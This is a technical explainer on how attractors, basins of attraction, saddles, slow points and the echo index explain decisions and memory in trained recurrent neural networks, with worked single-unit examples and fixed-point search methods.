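# Attractors, basins and separatrices as explanations of decisions in trained recurrent networks

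## Stable states, basins and boundaries in a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network is an artificial network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its *state*, from each step to the next. Engineers apply such networks to text and time series, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks to study them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the connection weights until the outputs are correct, but it doesn't show how the network produces them. A network of a thousand units can have a million weights, far too many for anyone to work out the mechanism by inspecting them. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, treated trained networks as dynamical systems, in which a fixed rule turns the present state into the next one, and searched for the states where the motion stops or nearly stops. If a task asks for one of two answers,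 the network may have one resting state for each. Explaining a choice then means explaining why the state ended up at one of them and how close it came to reaching the other.

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural architectures, defines a state as the variables that are enough, given the present input, to determine what comes next without the earlier history. In symbols, x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u the input and F the *update map*. A separate readout converts the state into an output. In a network with N units, the state consists of N numbers, so we can picture it as a point that moves in discrete steps through N-dimensional space.

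### One unit

The smallest useful example has a single unit connected to itself:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t))

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A state that the map leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. When the input is zero, the fixed points are the solutions of x = tanh(2x), where 2 is the strength of the unit's self-connection. The three solutions are 0, about +0.9575 and about −0.9575.

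A state that starts at 0.1 passes through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954 on its way to +0.9575. A state that starts at −0.1 passes through the same values with a minus sign, and only a state that starts at exactly 0 stays there. The slope of the map explains the difference. Each step multiplies a small displacement from a fixed point by the slope there, which for this map is 2(1 − x²). The slope is 2 at 0, so displacements double, and about 0.166 at ±0.9575, so displacements shrink to about a sixth of their size.

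An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that all nearby states approach. The two outer points are attractors, and 0 is a repeller. The *basin of attraction* of an attractor contains every starting state from which the network ends there: all positive numbers for +0.9575, all negative numbers for −0.9575. The boundary between two basins is the *separatrix*, here the single point 0. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, start from the continuous-time counterpart, dx/dt = x − x³, which rests at −1, 0 and 1 and again has its separatrix at the unstable point in the middle. (In continuous time the test for an attractor is a negative slope. There the slope is −2 at the outer points and +1 at 0.)

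Small disturbances die out near an attractor. A disturbance of 0.05 at +0.9575 shrinks to less than 0.01 after one step, so the unit can keep storing one bit of information: which basin its state is in. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes a network that has to remember which of two decisions it made. It also notes a drawback, which is that the same shrinking wipes out the gradients that training relies on.

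Near the separatrix at 0, the state moves slowly. It only doubles at each step, so starting ten times closer to 0 adds three or four steps. The state passes 0.9 at the fifth step when it starts from 0.1, at the eighth from 0.01, and at the twelfth from 0.001.

Lowering the self-connection from 2 to 1 makes the slope at 0 exactly 1. A state of 0.1 then moves only to 0.0997 in one step. A state like this, which changes very little per step but isn't a fixed point, is called a *slow point*. If nearby states approach a curve of fixed or nearly fixed points, the curve is called a *line attractor*. A network can store a graded quantity as a position along this curve, instead of storing one of a few alternatives.

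### Many units

With N units, a small displacement is a vector, and the slope is replaced by the *Jacobian*, an N × N table of how strongly each number in the next state responds to each number in the present one. For a network x(t+1) = tanh(Wx(t)) with weight matrix W, the entry in row i and column j at a fixed point is (1 − xᵢ²)Wᵢⱼ. For a single unit with weight 2, this reduces to the slope 2(1 − x²). Each time step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the displacement stays on the same line. In discrete time, a direction is stable if its eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1 and unstable if the absolute value is above 1 (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*). Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and produce spirals, which follow the same rule.

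A fixed point with some stable and some unstable directions is a *saddle*, and the set of all states that converge to it is its *stable manifold*. A single unit has only one direction, so it cannot have a saddle, but two unconnected copies of it have four. The pair has nine fixed points: four attractors, where both numbers are ±0.9575; a repeller at (0, 0); and four saddles, where one number is 0 and the other is ±0.9575. Each saddle has the eigenvalues 2 and 0.166. Any state on the upper half of the vertical axis keeps its first number at 0 while its second goes to 0.9575, so this half-axis is the stable manifold of the saddle at (0, 0.9575). It is also the boundary between the upper-left and upper-right basins.

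The boundary between two basins in N dimensions normally has N − 1 dimensions, because dividing a space in two takes a surface with one dimension fewer than the space. A point divides a line and a curve divides a plane, but in three dimensions one can go around a curve. A state exactly on the boundary belongs to neither basin, and its successors stay on the boundary. In the simple case, they converge to a fixed point there that attracts along all N − 1 directions within the boundary and repels along the one direction that leads off it. This fixed point is a saddle with one unstable direction, and the boundary is its stable manifold. A saddle with two unstable directions has a stable manifold of only N − 2 dimensions, which is too few to divide the space by itself.

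*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) reports that, on cross-sections through the basins of such a network, the saddles lay on the boundaries to within numerical error. Dabholkar and Barak constructed an exception, an oscillating system with no fixed points on its separatrix, in which an unstable cycle separates a small stable oscillation from a large one. Eisenmann and colleagues also warn that a stable manifold can fall into disconnected pieces when the update map has no unique inverse.

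### Two tasks

Much of the work on trained networks uses one of two laboratory tasks. In the *flip-flop task*, each input channel is silent except for occasional brief pulses of +1 or −1. Each channel has a matching output that must show the sign of that channel's last pulse and ignore the other channels. With three channels, the network has 2³ = 8 combinations of signs to remember. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this version and found eight attractors, one per combination, with saddles between them that had one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them. Much smaller networks can perform versions with fewer channels. Dabholkar and Barak trained a network of two gated recurrent units, a standard type, on one channel and found two attractors and a saddle. A network of three units trained on two channels had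 four attractors.

Even the single tanh unit can handle one channel if the pulses have size 2. Its state x always lies between −1 and 1, so 2x − 2 is always negative. One pulse of −2 therefore puts the state below 0, and the map then takes it to −0.9575. A pulse of −1 is too weak, because it lowers the state from +0.9575 only to about 0.72, which is in the same basin, and the state returns to +0.9575.

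The *two-choice decision task* comes from experiments with monkeys. The monkey watches a patch of moving dots and reports with an eye movement whether they drift left or right. Only some percentage of the dots (the coherence) drift together, while the rest move at random. For artificial networks, researchers usually replace the dots with a noisy number whose average is slightly above or below zero, and the network must output the average's sign.

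In *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* (2006), Wong and Wang analysed a model of the monkey task with two variables, one for each of two groups of neurons that excite themselves and inhibit each other. While the dots are moving, the model has one attractor per direction and a saddle between them. Without noise, the saddle's stable manifold is exactly the boundary between the two basins. Stronger motion enlarges the basin of the correct choice. At 6.4% coherence the starting state typically lies in that basin but close to the boundary, so noise sometimes carries the state across and the model chooses wrongly. At 51.2% the boundary is too far away for this to happen, and the model makes no errors.

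The model also explains why monkeys take longer when they answer wrongly. On an error trial the state has to cross the stable manifold, and it tends to travel along the manifold towards the saddle, where movement is slow. The time spent there grows with the logarithm of one over the distance from the saddle, the same relation that makes the single unit take its three or four extra steps.

### The form of the explanation

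Under this proposal, input moves the network's state, and once the input ends, the update map takes the state to the attractor of whichever basin it is in. That basin is the network's choice. An error occurs when noise or misleading evidence pushes the state across the separatrix, or when a pulse that should push it across fails to.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) splits each step into a fixed map without input and a varying push from the input, and notes that a state that crosses a basin boundary of the fixed map will move toward a different attractor. The split is clearest for brief pulses, because a sustained stimulus, such as the moving dots, changes the basins while it is on.

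This is a stronger claim than that the network's states differ between one answer and the other. Even nearly identical states should lead to opposite answers if the separatrix runs between them, and distant states should lead to the same answer if they are on the same side. A state's distance to an attractor is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to the answer. A perturbation should change the answer only if it moves the state across the separatrix, and the shortest way across need not point toward the other attractor.

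In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) propose, in nearly these terms, that a trial begins in the basin of the correct choice and that noise drives the state across the separatrix on error trials. They recorded neurons in two monkeys judging whether a checkerboard was mostly red or mostly green, and fitted a model in which a single hidden variable moves with noise over a curve of hills and slopes. In all conditions, the curve sloped down towards the correct choice and had one barrier in front of the wrong one. Fitting the model to spikes simulated from an attractor network gave a curve of the same shape. The model was fitted without using the animals' choices, but its hidden variable predicted them with a median balanced accuracy of 89.9% in one monkey and 73.2% in the other.

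That is good evidence for a barrier but weaker evidence for a separatrix in the full sense, because the boundary in a one-variable model can only be a point. The evidence also concerns brains, so whether a trained network works this way has to be tested separately for each network.

### Where the idea came from

The field first used attractors to explain memory. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network of on/off units whose stable states are its memories. When the network starts from part of a memory, it settles into the whole memory. Hopfield found that a network with 30 units and five stored memories reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when at most five units started out wrong, an early measurement of how far a basin extends. Neuroscientists later applied the idea to choices, with one attractor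 per option. Wong and Wang's two-variable model simplifies an earlier model of this kind that had about 2,000 spiking neurons.

In all of these models, a designer chose the mechanism. Sussillo and Barak instead studied networks that had learned a task without built-in attractors, and looked for the fixed points and slow points that training had produced. Most later work took the same approach. Eisenmann and colleagues observe that nearly all available algorithms locate fixed points and cycles, and that few researchers had tried to compute the manifolds that divide the state space between them. Dabholkar and Barak similarly object that a list of fixed points is not enough to determine whether a given perturbation will cross a boundary. In 2025, both groups published methods for tracing these boundaries.

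### Why the landscape is only a picture

Drawings of attractors often show a ball rolling over hills and valleys, with an attractor at the bottom of each valley and a separatrix along each ridge. This picture is accurate for Hopfield's network. If the connection from unit i to unit j equals the one from j to i, and the units update one at a time, then the energy E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ (where T is the connection strengths and V is the units' values) falls with each change of state until the network stops at a local minimum. *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that Koiran proved a related theorem for units that all update together.

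*State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) states that a recurrent network with symmetric connections, no negative self-connections and an activation function like tanh ends at a fixed point or in a cycle of two states.

A general recurrent network has no energy function. Training does not keep the connections symmetric, and without symmetry a network may cycle or wander chaotically. Even the single unit cycles when its self-connection is changed from 2 to −2, and it ends up alternating between +0.9575 and −0.9575. Its energy could not fall at every step, because the unit returns to the same state, and therefore the same energy, after two steps. Networks without symmetry can still have attractors and basins. When Hopfield gave 30 units random, asymmetric connections, most runs ended in one of a few stable states, though the network occasionally entered a simple cycle and sometimes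 wandered chaotically within a small region.

*Attractor landscape* is best taken to mean a network's attractors, basins and separatrices together, without assigning heights to the network's states. Wong and Wang draw hills and valleys for their own model but call the drawing "purely illustrative", because it has one dimension and the model needs two. Heights can be estimated for noisy networks, however. *Quantifying the Landscape of Decision Making From Spiking Neural Networks* estimates them for a decision network, where barrier heights correlate with the times the network takes to escape from an attractor. But the heights leave out part of the motion, a circulating flow of probability. This flow makes the network's route from one attractor to another differ from its route back.

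## Choosing which dynamics to map

Basins are defined for an update map that stays the same at every step, but in a network that reads a sequence, every new input changes the map. For example, the single unit x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)) has its attractors at ±0.9575 and its separatrix at 0 only while u is zero.

The usual remedy is to hold the input constant at one value. This turns the driven network into an autonomous one, the *frozen-input map*, which has attractors and basins in the ordinary sense. These apply only to that input value, which is why Al Mubasher and Awad's function for locating fixed points takes the input as an argument.

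Many laboratory tasks suit this treatment because their inputs change only a few times per trial. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained networks on a task with four periods. A cue comes on, a stimulus shows a direction on a circle, the stimulus disappears for a delay, and the network reports the direction after a go signal. Apart from noise, the inputs are constant within each period, so Driscoll and colleagues treated each period as a separate autonomous system. During the delay, the state settles on a ring of fixed points, where its position stores the direction. The go signal rotates the ring so that the readout can pick up this position.

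The cue and delay periods have identical inputs (cue on, stimulus off), so they share one frozen map, with a ring of fixed points and another fixed point in the middle. The state goes to the middle in the cue period but to the ring in the delay period, because the stimulus presented between the two periods has moved it. Explaining either period therefore requires both the frozen map and the state in which the period begins.

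### Three effects of an input

With the input held at u, the fixed points of the single unit satisfy x = tanh(2x + u). Solving for u gives u = artanh(x) − 2x, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Four values of u show what happens:

| Held input | Lower attractor | Separatrix | Upper attractor | Slope at lower attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0 | 0.958 | 0.166 |
| 0.2 | −0.930 | −0.203 | 0.973 | 0.269 |
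| 0.5 | −0.802 | −0.585 | 0.986 | 0.714 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.989 | none |

As a positive input grows, the lower attractor and the separatrix move closer together until they merge at x = −0.7071, where the slope 2(1 − x²) equals 1. The formula gives u ≈ 0.533 at that point. Negative inputs do the same to the upper attractor, so the unit has two attractors only while the held input is below about 0.533 in magnitude. This kind of merger is a *saddle-node bifurcation*, which *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) lists as one of the five basic ways a map's fixed points or cycles can change as a single parameter varies.

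A brief pulse can push the state across a boundary that is in the same place before and after the pulse, as in the flip-flop task. At the lower attractor, 2x is −1.915, so a pulse must exceed 1.915 to bring the unit above 0 in a single step.

A weak input that stays on can instead move the boundary past the state. With no input, a unit at −0.15 falls to −0.9575. Holding the input at 0.2 moves the separatrix to −0.203, below the state, so the unit goes to the upper attractor if the input lasts long enough. After one step the state is about −0.1, and it falls back if the input stops then. After three steps it is about 0.2, and it continues to the upper attractor even if the input stops.

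An input above 0.533 removes the lower attractor. An input held at 0.6 moves the unit's state from −0.9575 to −0.866, −0.811 and then −0.771, with the steps getting smaller as the state passes the place where the attractor used to be. The state reaches −0.146 at the eleventh step and 0.299 at the twelfth, so an input that lasts eleven steps leaves the memory unchanged, while one more step flips it. The twelve steps add up to 7.2 units of input, nearly four times the amount required in a single pulse. An input of 0.5 would never flip the memory, however long it lasted, and neither would any varying sequence of inputs that stayed below 0.533, because none of them could lift the state above −0.7071.

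Whether we describe an input as pushing the state or moving the boundary is partly a matter of convention. If an input of 0.2 lasts one step and is followed by silence, the states that end up at the upper attractor are those with 2x + 0.2 above 0, so the boundary just before the pulse is at −0.1. If the input lasts two steps, the boundary at its onset is at −0.150, and for three steps it is at −0.176. As the input gets longer, the boundary approaches −0.203, the separatrix of the frozen map. A one-step pulse of 1.915 moves the boundary to the lower attractor. Whether an input removes an attractor depends less on convention, because when it does, the boundary traced back in this way no longer stops short of the old attractor.

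Biologists who study gene switches have named some of these cases. In a *pursuit*, the state follows an attractor that moves as the input changes. In a *capture*, the state ends up in another basin, either because the separatrix has moved past it or because a bifurcation has rearranged the basins. The terms come from *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, a study of two genes that repress each other. *A damped oscillator imposes temporal order on posterior gap gene expression* later applied them to fly embryos. Researchers disagree about which of these effects determines a trained network's choice.

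### What the analyst has to choose

Choosing an input value for the map is easy only if the real input is constant. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that add up one of two noisy stimulus streams while a cue indicates which one. An analyst can freeze the cue at its true value, but the streams take a new random value at every step. The analyst has to replace them with a fixed value, such as their average, so the map describes a trial that never occurs.

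Varying the input shows how much the dynamics depend on the value chosen. Driscoll and colleagues moved from one input vector to another in twenty equal steps and located the fixed points at each step. An approximate ring was present at every step between the delay and response inputs, so they counted it as one structure that the two periods share. They point out that a break in this continuity would be harder to interpret, because a different path between the same two inputs might have no break.

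The analyst must also include the whole state, which is easy to get wrong with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used type of recurrent network. Each LSTM unit has two numbers, a hidden value h and a cell value c, so a network with 100 units has a state of 200 numbers. Both values are needed because the next c depends on the current c and on gates that depend on h. Searching over h alone can produce false fixed points. For example, suppose a unit counts by adding 1 to c at every step, and its output gate stays open. Its h is roughly tanh(c), which is above 0.995 once c reaches 3 and then barely changes as the count keeps rising, so an analyst who looked only at h would report a stable state.

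The region of state space to search also matters, because networks often have fixed points that play no part in the period under study. Driscoll and colleagues trained one network on 15 tasks and found from several to hundreds of fixed points that belonged to other periods. They usually treated the fixed point closest to the state at the end of the period as the relevant one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it always selects a point, even if the network doesn't use it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* reports some solutions in which unstable fixed points existed, but the activity did not run along them and the network did not appear to store the running sum there.

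A memory may not have an attractor of its own. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) describes some networks that hold a memory at a stable fixed point and others that hold it in states that drift slowly toward a single fixed point shared by all memories. In the second kind, all the memories lie in one basin, so a map of basins cannot distinguish them. The frozen map shows what would happen if the delay never ended, but training constrains the network only during the trial. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025), adding a waiting period after the response changed whether networks learned stable points or cycles.

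Finally, the analyst can work with all the numbers in the state or with a few combinations of them. Driscoll and colleagues searched for fixed points in the full space and used the main directions of variation (the principal components) for plotting. This is safer than reducing the state first, because two states that coincide in a plot can lie on opposite sides of a separatrix if they differ along a direction the plot leaves out, and a direction with little variance can still decide the outcome. The analyst can also fit a smaller dynamical model to the activity, but Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) warn in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* that such a model can reproduce activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics.

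### When the input changes quickly

Suppose the input to the single unit alternates between 0.6 and −0.6. Each frozen map has only one attractor, near the top for 0.6 and near the bottom for −0.6. If each value lasts 20 steps, the unit follows the input up and down regardless of where it started, as the two maps suggest. If the input switches at every step, the unit keeps its memory of which side it started on, even though either input would erase that memory if it lasted. A unit that starts at −0.9575 then alternates between about −0.877 and −0.982 forever, and one that starts at +0.9575 does the same on the positive side.

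In *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, Ashwin and Ceni (2023) constructed a more extreme case in which two maps each have one attractor but produce infinitely many stable responses when they alternate at every step. Their simulations suggest that holding each map for two steps is enough to leave only one stable response.

In the single-unit example, freezing the input at its average of zero would have given the right number of responses. But freezing slow inputs at their actual values and fast inputs at their average fails when the fast inputs fluctuate enough to carry the state over the boundary now and then, as an example below shows.

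### The echo index

One can avoid freezing anything by counting the stable responses to the actual input sequence. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) uses the concept of an *entire solution*, a sequence of states from the infinite past to the infinite future that obeys the update map under the given inputs. Such a solution is uniformly attracting if the states in some neighbourhood around it converge to it, with the same bound on convergence time for every starting time. The *echo index* for that input sequence is the number of uniformly attracting solutions, provided that they stay some minimum distance apart and together attract almost all starting states. Without input, the single unit has echo index 2, and its two uniformly attracting solutions stay at ±0.9575. The index has no definite value if, for example,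 some starting states lead to a cycle or to chaos without input.

The echo index is named after the *echo state property*, which a network has for an input sequence if only one entire solution exists. The idea is that the effect of the starting state fades, so that the network's present state depends only on the inputs it has received. Engineers have long treated the property as the mark of a reliable network. An echo index of 1 means nearly the same thing, but Ceni and colleagues give an example that has the echo state property without having echo index 1. The map is x(t+1) = tanh(u(t)x(t)/(1 + |x(t)|)), with u equal to 2/3 before time zero and 1.5 from then on. Its only entire solution is x = 0, so it has the echo state property. After time zero, however, that solution repels nearby states, and almost every starting state goes to one of two other values. The echo index is undefined here,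 which seems more sensible. Conversely, a network with echo index 1 may lack the echo state property, because it can have other entire solutions as long as they attract only a negligible set of states.

Some tasks require an index of 2 or more, because a network that has to act on an earlier instruction needs more than one stable response to the same later inputs. Ceni and colleagues trained a network of 500 units to pass on one of two varying signals, depending on whether the last control pulse had meant "on" or "off". They then stopped the pulses, kept the signals running, and started the network from 100 random states. Every run converged to one of two responses, both of which kept changing with the signals, so neither was a fixed point.

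### A boundary that moves

Ceni and colleagues also give a small example in which the boundary is visible. Their network has two units with no connections between them. At each step, a unit's new value is three quarters of its old value plus a quarter of a tanh term. The self-connection weights inside the tanh are 0.5 for the first unit and 1.5 for the second. The input at each step is either (0.25, 0.15) or (−0.25, −0.15), with equal probability.

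Both frozen maps have two attractors, one above the other, with a saddle between them. Only the second unit can hold a memory, so each separatrix is a horizontal line. Solving for the saddles shows that this line is at a height of about −0.324 for the positive input and +0.324 for the negative one. Between these heights, the attractor a state would reach depends on which input lasts. For example, a state at height 0 would go to the upper attractor if the positive input lasted and to the lower one if the negative input did.

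The driven network nevertheless has exactly two stable responses. Under both maps, no state leaves the region above 0.54 or the region below −0.54, and any two states in the same region get closer together at every step. Ceni and colleagues used these two facts to prove that each region contains one uniformly attracting solution, whatever the order of the inputs.

The boundary between their basins is again a horizontal line, but its height changes from step to step, always staying between the two frozen separatrices. For one random sequence, its height at time zero was about −0.1132. Under the same inputs, a start at (0.1, −0.1) led to the upper response and a start at (0.1, −0.2) led to the lower one. The height of the line depends on the inputs still to come, just as the boundary before a pulse to the single unit depended on how long the pulse would last. During a trial, one therefore cannot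 determine which response a state between the two frozen separatrices will lead to until the remaining inputs are known.

States that start on the moving line stay on it and converge to a third solution, which moves erratically between the two frozen separatrices. This solution acts as the saddle, and it does not count towards the echo index because even a tiny displacement off the line grows. Two starting states that differed by 10⁻¹¹ in height followed almost the same path for about 230 steps before one went up and the other down.

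### How large an input, and how long

The echo index can change with the size of the input while the weights stay the same. Ceni and colleagues show this with a single unit, x(t+1) = tanh(1.01x(t) + wu(t)), where u is a random number between −1 and 1 and w sets the input's size. Without input, the attractors are at about ±0.17. A constant input larger than about 0.0007 removes one of them, by the same calculation that gave 0.533 for a self-connection of 2. With w = 0.0006, the unit kept two stable responses. With w = 0.01, it had only one, which jumped between the neighbourhoods of the two old attractors. The average input is zero in both cases, so a map made with the input held at its average would show two attractors but not the jumps.

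They also prove two general results. Inputs that stay close enough to a constant value preserve at least as many stable responses as the frozen map has strongly attracting fixed points. Very large inputs leave a single response, because they push every unit onto the flat part of its activation curve. (The second result needs every unit to receive a substantial input.)

For inputs between these extremes, the choice depends on how long each input value lasts. Ashwin and Ceni prove that if a network switches among maps whose only attractors are fixed points, and every input value lasts long enough, the separate maps give a lower bound on the number of stable responses, called the echo index. To find this bound, one starts at an attractor of one map, moves to the attractor of the next map whose basin contains it, and continues through the sequence. If one of the maps has a single attractor that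 draws in every state, the echo index is exactly 1.

They calculated how long an input must last to erase a memory in a two-unit network, where one input allows two attractors and another allows only one. The second input needed about 30 consecutive steps to bring every state from the upper half into the lower half. In sufficiently long simulations, the network always ended with one response if the second input could last more than 30 steps. If the second input came only in shorter runs, the network could keep two responses, provided the first input had enough time between those runs to restore the state. Otherwise, the effects of several short runs added up, and the memory could disappear even though no single run was long enough to erase it.

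A practical rule is to compare how long an input lasts with how long the network takes to settle. An attractor's *relaxation time* is the number of steps after which about a third of the slowest-shrinking disturbance is left. It equals −1/ln|λ|, where λ is the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. For the lower attractor of the single tanh unit with self-connection 2, this is about 0.6 steps with no input, 3 steps with an input of 0.5 and 11 steps with an input of 0.53. Hazelden and Shea-Brown describe the same slowing near bifurcations in general. The network therefore takes longest to settle under inputs that almost remove an attractor.

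The relaxation time at the final attractor can badly underestimate how long settling takes. With an input of 0.6, the only attractor has a relaxation time of about a third of a step, yet the unit needs 12 steps to get from the lower state to above 0. It spends nearly all of them crossing the slow region left by the vanished attractor. It is better to run the frozen map from the states in which the network actually enters the period and count the steps until they come close to an attractor. If the period lasts clearly longer than the slowest of these runs, the frozen map's attractors and basins describe the outcome. Otherwise, one has to run the network on the real inputs.

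Brief pulses are easier to analyze than inputs that never stop changing, as long as a long quiet period follows each pulse. The network doesn't need to settle during the pulse, because the outcome depends only on where the pulse leaves the state in the map drawn with the input held at its quiet-period value. Driscoll and colleagues give real-time tracking as an example of a task with constantly changing input, and acknowledge that their fixed-point analysis may not capture the dynamics there.

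## Finding and counting the stable states

The simplest way to find an attractor is to fix the input and run the network until its state stops changing. Running the network backwards finds repellers, if its update map has an inverse. Neither method finds a saddle, because a saddle repels nearby states along some direction whether time runs forwards or backwards. Explaining a choice also requires finding the saddles, since they usually lie on the boundary between the two outcomes.

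Sussillo and Barak therefore searched for states where the network hardly moves, whatever the direction of the movement. For a network that advances in steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(x) = ½ |F(x, u) − x|²

where u is the held input and the bars stand for the length of a vector. This is half the squared distance that the state covers in one step, so it is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. (Sussillo and Barak wrote it for continuous time, with the velocity in place of F(x, u) − x.)

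The single unit x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) shows why minimizing q finds unstable fixed points. Close to 0, each step roughly doubles x, so the state moves by about x and q is about ½x². The network carries states away from 0, but q has a minimum there. Between 0 and the upper attractor at +0.9575, q peaks at about 0.0355 when x = 0.4407. A downhill search on q that starts at 0.3 therefore ends at 0, the separatrix, although the network itself would take the same state to the upper attractor. So the number of searches that end at a point doesn't measure the size of its basin.

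### The search, step by step

A large network has many minima of q, and each search finds only one, so the analyst has to search from many starting points. Sussillo and Barak ran the trained network on its task and drew the starting points at random from the states it passed through, which keeps the search near the region the network uses. This is still the usual practice. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) drew 1,000 starting points from a network's normal behaviour.

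The number of starts limits what the search can find. If a fraction p of all starts leads to a given fixed point, then n independent starts miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 600 starts, a fixed point reached from one start in 200 has about a 5% chance of being missed. Checking whether the second half of the starts found any new points gives a rough idea of whether the search has run long enough.

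The analyst then needs a tolerance, a value of q below which a point counts as fixed. The fixed-point finder in the software library canns uses 10⁻¹² by default. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds* instead required the speed to be orders of magnitude below the speeds in normal behaviour, which has the advantage of adapting to the network. Several searches usually end at the same point with slightly different final digits, so the analyst next merges points that are within a small distance of each other.

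For each remaining point, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian show whether it is an attractor, a saddle or a repeller. (In Sussillo and Barak's continuous-time networks, a direction is stable if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative.)

Finally, one checks the labels by simulation. A network started near an attractor should return to it. For a saddle with one unstable direction, one starts the network slightly to each side of the saddle along that direction and lets it settle. These two runs also identify the two attractors that the saddle connects.

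### The three-bit flip-flop network

Sussillo and Barak applied this to their three-channel flip-flop network, which has eight memories and 24 possible single-bit changes between them. They ran the network through all 24 changes, picked 600 states from the trajectories and started a search from each. They kept the input switched off during the searches, which suits a task where the inputs are brief pulses.

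The searches found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, arranged like the corners of a cube when plotted along the three main directions of variation. Two had four unstable directions each, which leaves 16 saddles with one unstable direction. Trajectories started just off these saddles ended at the attractors on either side. Trajectories started from the two more unstable points seemed to connect three memories, and Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use for them.

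One could design a network by hand for the same task from three unconnected copies of the single tanh unit. It would have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 attractors at the corners of a cube, 12 saddles with one unstable direction on the edges, 6 saddles with two unstable directions on the faces, and a repeller in the centre. The trained network has the same arrangement of 8 attractors, but it has 16 saddles with one unstable direction, four more than the hand-designed network. This fits the observation that some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them.

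A list of fixed points doesn't show that the network uses them. Sussillo and Barak tested this for the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by increasing the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to the saddle before returning to the old memory. Pulses above a certain size moved the state to the new memory instead. This is what one would expect if the transition is decided at the saddle, though they showed it in detail for only one of the 24 transitions.

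### Slow points and the choice of tolerance

A minimum of q is not always a fixed point. Holding the single unit's input at 0.6 removes the lower attractor, but the state still slows down where that attractor used to be. Near there, the step length tanh(2x + 0.6) − x is smallest at x ≈ −0.741, where the slope of the map equals 1. The step at that point is about 0.0336, so q has a minimum of about 0.00056. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a *ghost* of a fixed point.

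With a tolerance of 0.001, the search would report an attractor or a repeller near −0.74, and an analyst would conclude that the unit can hold a memory under an input of 0.6, when that input actually erases the memory in twelve steps. Which label the search gives depends on which side of the minimum it happened to stop, because the slope at the exact minimum is 1, on the border between stable and unstable. With many units, the Jacobian of the update map likewise always has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at a ghost. An eigenvalue very close to 1 is therefore a reason to check q again before trusting the label.

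No tolerance is strict enough for every network, because a ghost can be arbitrarily slow. In the single unit, the attractor vanishes at a held input of u = 0.5328, and just above that value the minimum of q is (u − 0.5328)²/8. If u exceeds 0.5328 by less than about 0.000003, the ghost meets a tolerance of 10⁻¹². The state takes about 2,200 steps to move past the ghost.

Whether it matters that a point is slow rather than fixed depends on how long a trial lasts. A value of q corresponds to a step length of √(2q), so at q = 10⁻¹² the state moves about 0.0000014 per step, or 0.0014 in a thousand steps at that speed. If trials last fifty steps, such a point works as a memory even if the state would eventually drift away. The distinction becomes important only when the claim is about the number of attractors. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues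 (2026) fitted recurrent networks to the activity of another network and looked for "slow-moving points", which they note are commonly called fixed points.

Sussillo and Barak's network for a moving average shows how far apart the number of attractors and the contents of a memory can be. It had 100 units and received pulses of random size between −1 and 1, and after each pulse it had to output the average of the last two. This requires storing two graded values. A search for points with q below 10⁻⁴ found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, on which a position can encode both values. A much stricter search found only two fixed points on the sheet, an attractor and a saddle. Left alone for 1,000 seconds, the state drifts along the sheet in a pattern that these two points organise, but the gaps between pulses were never longer than 30 seconds. Counting attractors would give a memory with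 one possible content. (Even the two fixed points might be ghosts, as Sussillo and Barak acknowledge, because q was about 10⁻²¹ at both, which is tiny but not zero.)

### Why linearising at a slow point is only approximate

Near a slow point, the motion includes the drift of the point itself as well as the linear part described by the Jacobian. For a small displacement d from a slow point s, the next state is approximately F(s) + J·d, where J is the Jacobian at s. Sussillo and Barak consider this approximation useful if the linear part of the motion is larger than both the drift and the omitted curvature terms.

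In the single unit with input 0.6, this condition fails. The slope at the ghost is 1, so a displacement neither grows nor shrinks, and the linear approximation predicts that the unit's state rises by a steady 0.0336 per step. The unit reaches −0.736 after four steps. At the predicted rate it would need 22 more steps to get above 0, but it takes only eight because its steps get longer as it leaves the ghost. With more units, the approximation can still correctly describe directions other than the slow one. In a two-variable example from Sussillo and Barak, the ghost strongly attracts states along one direction while they drift slowly along the other, and this attraction explains why different trajectories merge into one path.

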